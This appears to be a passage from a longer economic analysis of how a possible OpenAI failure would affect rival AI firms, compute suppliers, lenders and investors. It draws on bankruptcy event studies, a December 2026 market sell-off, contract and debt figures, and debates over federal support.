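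Debt matters partly because it magnifies shareholders' losses. Suppose bad news takes $4 off the value of a business worth $100. If it has no debt, its shareholders lose 4%. If it owes $80, their stake falls from $20 to $16, a 20% loss. So a bigger fall in an indebted company's shares is not a sign that investors learned something worse about its business. Debt should magnify gains in the same way, but an indebted company may not be able to borrow more to serve a failed rival's customers.

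Concentration matters because if hundreds of companies compete for a failed company's customers, each gets few, and competition soon removes any extra profit. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Jindal and Slotegraaf call an industry highly concentrated if the index is above 0.25, following American competition guidelines. Evans's half a dozen leading model developers would score about 0.17 if they had equal shares, but 0.27 if two of them had 40% and 30% and the other four split the rest evenly.

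Later studies also found that competitors lose value on average. *The Intra-industry Effects of Chapter 11 Filings* (Caton, Donaldson and Goh, 2012) examined 183 filings and reported its result alongside a 1997 result from Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija. Jindal and Slotegraaf covered 542 bankruptcies in 163 industries, with 4,923 observations of companies whose rival had filed for bankruptcy.

| Study | Filings | Window | Rivals' average abnormal return |
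|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and Stulz | 59, from 1970 to 1989 | 11 days | −1.07% |
| Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija | Not given here | 3 days | −0.56% |
| Caton and colleagues | 183, from 1979 to 1994 | 3 days | −0.51% |
| Jindal and Slotegraaf | 542, from 1980 to 2017 | 1 day | −0.21% |

Small percentage losses among rivals can add up to a large sum, because rivals are usually worth far more in total than the company that failed. In the sample Ferris and his co-authors used, rivals together lost $3.32 of share value for every dollar that the bankrupt company's shareholders lost. If the other listed AI companies were worth $10 trillion, a 1% fall would cost their owners $100 billion.

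Reactions vary widely from rival to rival. When United Airlines filed for bankruptcy, Midwest Express fell by 10%, American, Continental and Delta by 6% to 7%, and JetBlue and Southwest by 2% to 3%. When the chip maker Spansion filed, LSI fell by 13%, AMD by 8% to 9%, and Texas Instruments by 2% to 4%. These figures, from Jindal and Slotegraaf, are changes in price. Adjusting for the market would reduce the Spansion figures, because the company filed in March 2009, when share prices were falling almost everywhere. The United figures may reflect an information effect, since American, Continental and Delta were large, old airlines like United, while JetBlue and Southwest were low-cost carriers.

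Similarity seems to matter in other industries too. Rivals whose technology overlaps more with the bankrupt company's suffer a worse information effect. Rivals that have branched out into related businesses gain more from the failure, while those that have branched out into unrelated ones are more vulnerable. Ferris and his co-authors found that shares had fallen by 4.68% for rivals that went bankrupt themselves within three years and by 0.49% for the rest, so investors seem to have had some idea of which companies shared the problem.

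It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products built with similar technology, which points to a strong information effect, but they also have few competitors, so each could gain customers if the other failed. The bankrupt companies in these studies were also much smaller. Half of the companies in Caton and colleagues' sample had a market value below $12.5 million, and no sample included a company valued at anything near $1.25 trillion.

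### How solid the findings are

The average loss is better established than the exceptions. Haensly, Theis and Swanson (2001), in *Reassessment of Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, repeated Lang and Stulz's study with changes meant to reduce bias. They were concerned about the $120 million threshold and about a 1979 change in American bankruptcy law, which fell in the middle of the original study's period. Hurulean reports that they found no significant effect in either direction.

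Evidence that rivals gain in concentrated industries is mixed. Ray describes a 1994 study by Kim and Papaioannou in which rivals lost more where there was less competition, and a 1995 study by Akhigbe and Madura in which rivals did better when the company closing down had more monopoly power. Jindal and Slotegraaf, using a much larger sample, found no clear effect from industry concentration, a rival's own debt or the similarity of share returns individually. Their result doesn't directly contradict the evidence of gains, because they mainly compared each industry with itself over time and did not single out concentrated industries with little debt. They also found that research spending helped a company when its rival failed in a concentrated industry and hurt it in a fragmented one, though the difference was worth only a few million dollars for the average company.

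Hurulean's own results for Europe are in the opposite direction to the American average. After 89 bankruptcies between 2008 and 2013, the cost of insuring competitors' debt against default fell slightly, which suggests that the competitive effect was larger. The study is a student thesis that used price indices for whole sectors, so it is only weak evidence that the American results don't hold everywhere.

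The best direct evidence for the information effect comes from earnings forecasts. Caton and colleagues measured how much stock analysts cut their forecasts for a company after a rival filed for bankruptcy. Analysts tend to start out too optimistic and lower their forecasts as the year goes on, so the researchers subtracted the usual revisions. Over the month of the filing and the next five months, the additional cuts came to about 22 cents of annual earnings per $100 of share price. The rivals whose forecasts fell most also tended to have the worst share returns. Lenders also charge companies more interest on new loans in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, according to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, though the increase is smaller in concentrated industries. Companies that need to borrow for data centres would pay this extra interest even if they had taken some of the failed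 company's customers.

### Why a big failure can cause a small reaction

Investors adjust prices before a company files for bankruptcy. Suppose a chip maker's shares would be worth $100 if OpenAI survived and $80 if it failed. If investors think failure is 70% likely, they will pay about 0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $100, or $86. When OpenAI files for bankruptcy, the shares fall from $86 to $80, a loss of 7%, although they are worth 20% less than if OpenAI had survived. If investors had been 95% sure of the failure, the price would already have been $81 and the loss on the day only about 1%.

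In general, when a company fails, its rivals' share prices move that day by the full effect of the failure multiplied by the probability that investors had given to the company's survival. Most companies that go bankrupt have been in trouble for some time (WorldCom's shares had lost nearly all their value before it filed for bankruptcy in 2002), so the averages above probably understate how much a failure matters to rivals.

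Helwege and Zhang (*Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, 2014) found evidence that trouble at one financial company affects its rivals' share prices. They compared 142 bankruptcies with 149 cases of severe distress between 1980 and 2010, dating each case of distress by the company's worst day on the stock market in three years. They left out rivals that had lent money to the troubled company, so that losses on those loans would not be mistaken for a reaction to the news. The other rivals' share prices reacted more to distress than to bankruptcy, perhaps because investors knew most of the bad news well before the filing.

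Price changes in the months before the filing do not settle the size of the effect. Caton and colleagues found that rivals had an abnormal loss of 4.8% between 250 and 31 trading days before the filing, far more than the 0.51% around the filing itself. But the same industry slump could have hurt the rivals and bankrupted the weakest company, so the 4.8% can't all be attributed to the coming failure. Ferris and his co-authors, by contrast, found that rivals which survived had gained in the hundred days before the filing, and suggested that investors had already allowed for the customers they would win.

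A reaction of zero is also hard to interpret. Brewer and Jackson (2002), in *Inter-industry Contagion and the Competitive Effects of Financial Distress Announcements*, list three possible explanations: investors failed to absorb the news, had expected it, or thought the trouble was peculiar to one company. Two opposite effects of the same size would also give zero. Anyone arguing from a zero reaction that OpenAI's failure meant nothing for the rest of the industry would have to rule out the other explanations.

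Brewer and Jackson also found that bad news about banks' property loans lowered the share prices of life insurers, which held similar loans. Most event studies would miss such an effect because they identify rivals by official industry codes. Chip makers, compute providers and model developers have different codes, so a standard study of OpenAI's bankruptcy could leave out the companies that lost most.

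Even a perfect measurement would show only what investors believed. Smith fears that investors would wrongly judge the whole AI sector by OpenAI, and an event study cannot distinguish that mistake from a sound judgement. If investors overreacted, prices should recover later, but other news will also have moved prices by then.

For someone who has already taken OpenAI's failure into account, a fall in AI shares is additional evidence only if investors knew something that person did not. The lower price also makes it easier for new buyers to earn an adequate return.

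### The sell-off of 4 December 2026

OpenAI has not failed, but investors' reaction to its disappointing sales is a partial test of how share prices would respond if it did. Late on Thursday 3 December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its sales target for the fourth quarter. Its annualised revenue, which combines subscriptions with a projection of recent usage over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% less than the company had expected. On Friday, investors sold shares across the AI industry, as Deutscher (2026) describes in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives further figures.

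| Company or index | Business | Change on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model developer | +4% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Models, cloud computing, chips and search | More than −2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | More than −3% |
| Nvidia | Chips | Almost −8% |
| AMD | Chips | −8% |
| CoreWeave | Compute provider | −12% |
| Nebius and Iren | Compute providers | −11% each |
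| Nasdaq Composite | Index dominated by technology companies | −2.4% |
| S&P 500 | Index of large American companies | −1.5% |

Neither of the two obvious explanations for OpenAI's weak sales fully explains why Anthropic rose while the industry's suppliers fell. The first is that customers did not like OpenAI's products. 每日经济新闻 attributes the problem largely to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. That would help Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why suppliers fell so far, because a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still needs computing capacity. The second is that people want less AI than the industry had hoped. Deutscher writes of slowing demand among businesses and consumers. That would hurt suppliers, but it should have hurt Anthropic too.

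Investors may have partly believed both. Anthropic can win customers from OpenAI, so for Anthropic the competitive effect could outweigh the information effect. Chip makers and compute providers sell to the developers and can't win OpenAI's customers, so they would suffer from the information effect and from any loss on their own contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI is a customer of CoreWeave, but shares in Nebius and Iren fell almost as far as CoreWeave's. Fear about CoreWeave's dealings with OpenAI therefore probably doesn't explain most of its fall, unless investors thought its competitors were equally exposed.

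Alphabet would also be an obvious alternative for OpenAI's customers, but its shares fell about as much as the Nasdaq. Its older businesses are so large that a gain in AI could easily have been too small to show in its share price.

This is a reasonable interpretation of the day, but Nvidia also confirmed then that its quarterly report would be late and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls. It said that senior managers had not reported relationships as its rules required. Jindal and Slotegraaf's procedure would have dropped Nvidia because of this other news. AMD fell just as much, which is harder to explain, because it should have gained if investors had thought the trouble was Nvidia's alone. They may have been worried about demand for AI chips or about accounting at other chip makers, or they may have sold everything related to chips.

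On the same day, the US government reported that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Adjusting for the market removes some of the effect of that news. With a β of 2 against the S&P 500, for instance, CoreWeave's expected return would have been about −3% and its abnormal return about −9%. But AI companies make up a large part of the index, so the adjustment also removes some of the effect of OpenAI's news.

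Anthropic's rise is the weakest evidence of all. Its shares had traded for only about two weeks, which is too short a time to estimate how they normally moved. They had also risen on each of the previous six trading days, and Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares. According to a 每日经济新闻 headline, Anthropic was down more than 3% before the market opened on the 4th. Investors may have first taken OpenAI's news as a bad sign for Anthropic and changed their minds during the day, but the trading history is too short to tell.

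Chance alone could also produce large movements. In Jindal and Slotegraaf's data, individual abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, nearly thirty times the average effect. Distinguishing an effect that small from zero would take more than 3,000 independent observations. Detecting a much larger effect would take fewer, but a dozen related companies on one afternoon are hardly more than a single observation.

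A missed target is a setback, and investors who sold on 4 December may still have thought that OpenAI would probably survive. If it does fail, much of the share-price reaction will already have happened on days like this one. Measuring what its failure meant for other AI companies will require adding up how their shares responded to each piece of bad news along the way, and separating each response from the effects of whatever else happened that day.

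## Contracts, debt and shareholdings: how one failure could spread

Investors who sold shares in compute providers on 4 December 2026 may have taken OpenAI's weak sales as a sign of weak demand for AI everywhere. Some may simply have worried that OpenAI would not pay its bills. A failure can be evidence of an existing problem, but it can also create one by causing a *counterparty loss*, a loss that a firm's suppliers, lenders or shareholders bear because the firm cannot pay.

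A failure can cause losses at other companies without being evidence against the revenue claim, and the reverse is also possible. If fraud bankrupted OpenAI, that would be almost no evidence against the claim, but Oracle would still have built data centres for a customer that couldn't pay. If a tiny developer with no debts closed because nobody would pay what its models cost to run, hardly anyone else would lose money, but all its rivals would have reason to worry about their own revenue.

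A sound investment can fail because a counterparty defaults. The owner of a data centre may have built it at a fair price, for a market that needs the capacity, and still go bankrupt because its main customer stopped paying and its lenders would not wait for it to find another. Counting the two bankruptcies as separate evidence against AI would be double counting, because the customer's failure caused the owner's.

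### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so the best figures for its commitments come from its suppliers' filings and from company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds these up to $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts, nearly half the total for all buyers.

| Supplier | OpenAI's signed commitment | Can OpenAI cancel? |
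|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Partly |
| Others, probably mostly Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and AIStockWire does not give a separate figure for each.

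OpenAI would pay the $730 billion over several years, as the suppliers deliver the capacity, and the total could be less because some of the contracts set a maximum rather than a fixed amount. But OpenAI plans to spend more than it has contracted for. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn through $278 billion of cash, which investors or lenders would have to supply.

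The Oracle contract runs for five years, as Scott (2026) notes in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, so it averages $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion. Unless its sales grow, OpenAI could not cover the average annual payment even if it spent all its revenue on the contract.

Suppliers differ greatly in how much they depend on a few customers. Losing OpenAI's payments would hurt Microsoft, but it has a large business without them. *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline* (2026), by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the largest commitments from AI developers at 9.9 times one year's revenue for Oracle and 3,133 times for Nscale, a young data-centre company.

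### When the customer stops paying

If OpenAI went bankrupt, its suppliers would join its other creditors in claiming payment for computing it had already used, and might recover part of the money years later. If OpenAI kept operating, American bankruptcy law would let it choose which contracts to keep and which to drop. A supplier whose contract it dropped could claim damages, but would again be one creditor among many.

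The loss on a $300 billion contract would be far less than $300 billion, however, because the supplier would no longer have to provide the computing. It could cancel data centres it had not started and rent out those it had finished. The supplier would lose the most if the customer failed just after the supplier had spent the money on data centres.

On 20 November 2026, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract, after raising $20 billion in debt and equity (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Its campus in Abilene, where OpenAI trained one of its recent models, is nearly complete. Oracle meant to reassure investors, and its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading. The money makes it more likely that Oracle can build the data centres, but it does not help OpenAI pay for them.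 Oracle expects to spend more cash than it takes in until the second half of its 2028 financial year, so if OpenAI defaulted before then, Oracle would have little spare cash to absorb the loss.

A hypothetical example shows how small a disturbance can be enough to spread a failure. A compute provider has one customer, which pays it $3.0 billion a year. The provider spends $0.8 billion a year on running its data centres and $1.6 billion on interest and loan repayments (its *debt service*), which leaves a surplus of $0.6 billion. The customer fails, and the provider looks for another. The table shows the provider's results for the following year, assuming that running costs stay the same while the capacity is empty.

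| What happens | Revenue | After running costs | After debt service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer keeps paying | $3.0bn | $2.2bn | $0.6bn |
| New customer at once, at a 20% lower price | $2.4bn | $1.6bn | $0 |
| New customer after 2.4 months, at the old price | $2.4bn | $1.6bn | $0 |
| New customer after 1.2 months, at a 10% lower price | $2.43bn | $1.63bn | $0.03bn |
| New customer at once, at a 40% lower price | $1.8bn | $1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
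| New customer after six months, at a 20% lower price | $1.2bn | $0.4bn | −$1.2bn |

The provider's surplus disappears if it has to cut the price by a fifth or if the capacity stands empty for 2.4 months. Even at that lower price, customers pay three times what the data centres cost to run, so somebody will want to keep them running. A provider without debt would still make $1.6 billion a year from them, and one with half the debt service could survive a price cut of 46%. Without the loans, the default would make the provider less profitable but wouldn't bankrupt it.

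In the last row, the provider is short of cash in the first year but would break even in the second. Its lenders might let it postpone $1.2 billion of payments, or they could force it into bankruptcy over a shortfall lasting a few months.

### Loans that depend on the contracts

The lenders in that example would probably have lent the money because of the contract. Such a loan typically works like this:

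1. A compute provider signs a contract of several years with a model developer.
2. The provider, or a separate company that it sets up to own one project (a *special-purpose vehicle*), shows the contract to lenders. They lend more, or more cheaply, than they would without a customer.
3. The borrower buys chips with the loan and repays it out of the developer's payments. The lenders have the right to take the chips if the repayments stop.
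4. The developer fails, and the borrower cannot find another customer in time.
5. The lenders take the chips and try to sell them or rent them out. Other lenders to the same developer's suppliers are doing the same, in a market that has just lost one of its biggest buyers.

The lenders' protection is therefore weakest when they need it. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, chip makers often make such loans more attractive by guaranteeing that the chips will keep a certain value. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that a set of chips will be worth at least $5 billion in three years, and they then fetch only $3 billion. Nvidia pays the lender the missing $2 billion, in a year when its own sales are probably falling for the same reason. Such a guarantee may hardly appear in a company's accounts until the company has to pay.

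The European Central Bank also warned in its November 2026 review that the debts will last longer than much of what they pay for, especially advanced chips, as Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. If a chip is worth using for five years and the loan runs for ten, the borrower needs a new customer and new chips halfway through. This risk would exist even if no developer failed.

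Borrowing for AI has grown quickly. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) puts AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026 at $599 billion by 29 November, against $226 billion in all of 2025. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the two figures use different definitions, and neither includes the other. The Federal Reserve also put outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion, and private loans would add to that. Borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6% of the bonds issued by financially strong American companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

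The biggest cloud companies have also made commitments that do not count as debt, such as rent on unfinished data centres. The Federal Reserve found that seven companies together had more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and other commitments. The Bank of England put the biggest cloud companies' total commitments, including debt, at just over $4 trillion.

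The figure covers everything the companies might have to pay. It is not a forecast of losses, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that it is not a tally of losses already recognised. Adding up these commitments can also count the same money more than once. If OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, and Oracle rents the building from a developer that borrowed to build it, the same customer payments may have to cover all three commitments.

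No one knows how much of this depends on OpenAI, either. Much of the debt belongs to companies like Amazon and Alphabet, which can repay it with income from shopping or advertising. Borrowers with less other income are more worrying. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Oracle's long-term debt had risen in a year from $96 billion to $149 billion, while it held $31.3 billion in cash. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above the grades that many funds are not allowed to buy.

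Lenders are already charging weaker borrowers more. *Adding It Up: Bridge Work* (2026), also by Cape Fear Advisors, found that CoreWeave's newest loan facility cost one percentage point more than before, while the extra interest investors demanded on Oracle's bonds had been steady since July. If the provider in the example had to refinance $8 billion of debt at one percentage point more, its interest would rise by $80 million a year, about 13% of its surplus. Lenders could demand the higher rate just because they thought OpenAI might fail.

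### When the supplier is also a shareholder

Some of OpenAI's suppliers also own part of it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Later funding rounds have reduced Microsoft's percentage and raised the share price. Nvidia and Amazon were among the companies reportedly planning to invest early in 2026. If OpenAI failed, these companies would have to write down their stakes, which means reducing their value in the companies' accounts.

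A company's write-down can be much larger than the amount it invested. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a model developer, which is then worth $100 billion. Other investors later value the developer at $500 billion, and the cloud company records a $40 billion gain, although it has received no cash. Meanwhile, the developer spends the original $10 billion on the cloud company's computing, which costs $6 billion to provide, so the cloud company's accounts also include a $4 billion profit from that business.

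Then the developer fails and the cloud company writes down its stake by $50 billion. The cloud company is $6 billion worse off than if it had done nothing, although newspapers would report a $50 billion loss. It paid out $10 billion, got $10 billion back as revenue and spent $6 billion on the computing. In its accounts, a profit of $4 billion and a gain of $40 billion, less the $50 billion write-down, also come to a $6 billion loss.

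The cloud company's shareholders may still lose the $50 billion if they bought its shares assuming the stake was worth that much. They may also have expected the $4 billion profit to continue and grow. A company that invests in its own customer can lose the stake and the sales at the same time. This practice is called *circular financing*, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that it makes demand hard to gauge, because some customers are spending their suppliers' money.

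Microsoft lost $3.1 billion on its OpenAI stake in one quarter and gained $207 million on it a year later (Lange, 2026, *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says OpenAI's Collapse Could Trigger an Immediate Recession*). In the latest quarter it spent $39.37 billion on data centres and other equipment. Microsoft could afford to lose the stake, though its shareholders would notice the loss.

Alphabet and Amazon have large holdings in Anthropic, and those holdings could rise or fall in value if OpenAI failed. If Anthropic won enough of OpenAI's customers, Alphabet could gain on its stake, and Amazon could make up part of its loss on OpenAI.

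### Could OpenAI bring down the sector?

Ed Zitron, who doubts that generative AI has a mass market, described the damage OpenAI's failure would cause in an August 2026 essay, *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* Tiarsmith (2026) summarises his argument in an article of the same name. Zitron argues that OpenAI needs between $100 billion and $200 billion a year to survive, and that the backers that might provide it, such as Microsoft and Amazon, are already stretched. He adds that OpenAI's obligations exceed $800 billion and that its revenue growth slowed when it needed to speed up.

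Zitron's figure for the yearly need is higher than OpenAI's own projections imply. Even if the company burned all $278 billion in three years, it would need about $93 billion a year. But OpenAI made that projection in July, and by the end of November it was nearly 20% behind its revenue target. It was then trying to raise up to $20 billion, far less than either yearly figure.

Even if Zitron is right that the money will run out, the rest of the sector would suffer badly only if nobody else wanted the computing capacity that OpenAI had ordered. Zitron has reason to expect that, because he thinks there is little demand for generative AI at a price that covers its cost. But in that case the suppliers would lose money anyway because of weak demand, and OpenAI's failure would determine only when they lost it.

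The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Business Insider in June 2026 that Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave owe much of their market value to the expectation that OpenAI will need enormous numbers of chips and data centres. He expected trouble if OpenAI could not raise money on the stock market (Stan 2026, *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*). OpenAI has since postponed its listing.

There is some evidence for the link. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been hearing about $70 billion. Shares in three of its suppliers fell that day, CoreWeave's by 8%, Oracle's by 6% and Nvidia's by 3%, although OpenAI had not lost any customers. The gap between the two revenue figures arose because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's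 figure upwards to compare the companies. Cape Fear Advisors note, however, that the timing alone does not prove that the report caused the falls.

Marcus's argument holds only if the suppliers' share prices still reflect most of OpenAI's expected future orders and rivals would not place those orders instead. The first condition was more plausible in June than in December, after the shares did badly in the autumn.

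Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, makes the largest claim. On his podcast on 9 November 2026, he said he was starting to think that OpenAI's demise would push the United States into "an immediate recession". He argued that the big cloud companies would respond by cutting spending on data centres, and that the American economy has come to depend on that spending. He also pointed out that five customers accounted for 70% of what Nvidia's customers owed it.

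OpenAI may not be one of those five, because it gets much of its computing from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips themselves. Nvidia still depends heavily on OpenAI indirectly. Its finance chief said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing, and Nvidia had $279 billion of supply commitments of its own. If orders fell suddenly, Nvidia might have to pay for chips it could not sell.

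A recession would require much more than that. Suppose spending on data centres is 2% of the American economy and falls by half. That would directly reduce the economy by about 1%, or less if many of the chips come from abroad. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% would still grow. Eisman's worst case, a recession and a market crash, depends on a deeper cut or large further effects, such as shareholders spending less because they feel poorer. It also depends on the cloud companies cutting back rather than competing for OpenAI's customers. He gave it a 30% probability, the same as his bull case.

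### The comparison with 2008

The economist Gary Smith argued in November 2025 that OpenAI's failure would do much less harm than the bank failures of 2008. Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?* quotes his main reason, that the banks had borrowed far more heavily than technology companies. A company's *leverage ratio* is the value of its assets divided by the shareholders' stake. In 2008 the ratio was above 10 for commercial banks, 20 for the insurer AIG and between 30 and 40 for investment banks. A bank with a ratio of 10 fails if its assets lose 10% of their value, and one with a ratio of 40 fails if they lose 2.5%. Most big technology companies have little or no leverage, so they could lose everything OpenAI owes them without going bankrupt.

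That argument is still good for Microsoft or Amazon, but it is weaker for the whole sector than when he made it. The ECB found that free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, had turned negative in 2026 for most of the biggest cloud companies, and they now borrow to cover the difference. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.06 billion in one recent quarter. Oracle already had substantial debt, and it has the largest share of OpenAI's contracts. The hypothetical compute provider would have failed after losing just over a fifth of its revenue, much as an indebted bank can fail after a small loss on its loans.

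Some of the borrowing is outside the technology companies. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after AI investments it had made with borrowed money went wrong. Its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, according to Colliander. A fund in that position has to sell whatever it can, including shares in companies that have no dealings with OpenAI. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified some of the recent market falls, though the effects on other markets had been limited.

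Other institutions would be less likely to sell in a hurry. In a paper for the ECB's annual forum, the economist Torsten Slok (2026) argues that pension funds and insurers are financing much of the AI boom and provide more stable funding than banks, whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. He gives the example of a data centre that lasts 20 years, which suits a pension fund that will owe pensions in 20 years. This example fits the building better than the chips inside it, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner. A pension fund can wait for a loan to recover, but waiting will not help if the chips are worthless by then.

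The Federal Reserve found that the largest American banks also had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved in financing AI computing, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports. That includes loans to big technology firms and electricity companies, many of which would easily survive OpenAI's failure. In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". But AI companies have since issued more than twice as much debt as in the whole of 2025.

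### Would other buyers take the capacity?

Whether the pessimists are right depends mostly on how quickly someone else would rent OpenAI's computers, and at what price. Optimists reply that ChatGPT's users would move to Claude or Gemini, whose developers would then need more computing and would get it from OpenAI's former suppliers.

Judging by OpenAI's accounts, this reply seems about half right. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and operating loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion. Customers covered about 48% of those costs and investors covered the rest. If every customer moved to a rival and paid the same price, the rival would have $10 billion a quarter to spend. The other $10.9 billion would have to come from investors, who might not give a competitor that much after losing money on OpenAI. The calculation is rough, since OpenAI's costs include salaries and marketing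 as well as computing. Even so, other buyers could replace all of OpenAI's demand only if investors were still willing to fund losses in AI.

Anthropic is the most obvious buyer, and it clearly wants capacity, since it signed or amended $245 billion of contracts after June 2026. It has also made $441.7 billion of commitments that it can't cancel, and it must pay for some of them whether or not it uses the computing. It might therefore take OpenAI's customers and serve them from data centres it has already arranged to rent.

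Suppliers with unfinished sites could stop building instead of finding new tenants. Those with finished data centres would compete to fill them, and nobody knows whether the price would fall by 5% or by 50%. A provider that fails if the price drops by 20% would survive the smaller fall but not the larger one.

### The dispute over federal support

The question of who would pay for the losses became political in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing that pays for AI chips. Taxpayers would then repay lenders if the borrower failed, so lenders would charge less interest. A rate one percentage point lower would save a company $1 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Critics took Friar's suggestion as a request for a bailout. She withdrew it within hours,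 saying that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her wording had confused the point.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major companies with leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone was really asking for a bailout.

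Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said that governments should not pick winners, and that if OpenAI got things wrong it should fail and other companies would carry on. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, but he treated these as a separate matter because the country had its own reasons to want the factories. OpenAI had also asked the government in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres. Altman's distinction between factories and data centres is valid, but the extended credit would still have used public money to reduce OpenAI's costs.

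Sacks and Altman agreed that one company's failure need not harm the others. That may well be true for the supply of good models, since several companies make them. But the failed company's lenders and suppliers could still lose money. Sacks's argument applies to them only if the companies that replace it also rent the data centres it rented.

Gary Smith doubted a rescue for a different reason. The big banks that the government helped in 2008 were fundamentally profitable and repaid the money with interest within a few years. OpenAI has no such record, so the government could not count on getting its money back. The promises of 2025 do not bind anyone, however. A government that would refuse to save OpenAI's shareholders might still help lenders or pension funds if their losses threatened the wider economy. Lenders who expected that help would have less reason to be careful now.

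### Which of the four claims the losses can damage

The claim that AI is useful is the least threatened by a failure that spreads. A model would still write software as well as before if its developer failed to pay Oracle. Users might have to change suppliers, and a credit crisis would delay some useful products.

If OpenAI failed, losses to its counterparties could directly make claims about those companies false. An investor could be right that CoreWeave was well run and that the world needed its data centres, and still lose everything because CoreWeave depended on customers that could not pay.

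The revenue claim is harder to damage this way, because it concerns money from outside the industry. If OpenAI fails to pay Oracle $5 billion, Oracle loses that money, but the amount customers have paid for AI does not change. The default can reduce that amount indirectly, for example if working data centres stand empty, lenders stop financing projects that would have paid for themselves, or a recession leaves customers with less to spend. These effects could be serious if Eisman is right. A government rescue would not restore the revenue claim, because taxpayers' money is not revenue from customers.

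The price claim is the most vulnerable. Investors who bought shares and bonds in late 2026 paid prices that assumed many of these contracts would run for years, and a default could cost them heavily even if demand for AI kept growing. Another investor could profit from the default, however. Suppose the lenders in the example seized the data centres and sold them for half what the provider owed, to a buyer who borrowed the whole price on the same terms. The buyer's debt service would be $0.8 billion a year instead of $1.6 billion. With a new customer paying 20% less than the old one, the buyer would have a surplus of $0.8 billion a year, more than the first owner ever made.

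## Why a technology can succeed while its investors lose

The buyer in that example does better than the first owner only because it paid less. Shareholders may likewise be right that a technology will change the world and still lose money, because the companies that sell it keep too little of the value it creates or because the shares already cost too much.

### Who keeps the gains

The commoditisation that Noah Smith fears for OpenAI would be good for its customers. If an AI program saves a law firm $100 on every contract and several competing companies sell similar programs, the law firm keeps most of the $100, at least until rival law firms buy one too and clients start to expect lower fees.

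The Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of such savings innovators keep. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he estimated the profits above the normal return on capital that companies earn because they have innovated, which he named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These profits should rise with productivity if innovators keep the savings, but hardly change if competition passes the savings on through lower prices. Nordhaus made estimates for American business outside farming and for major industries, and concluded that producers had captured only a minuscule fraction of the gains to society.

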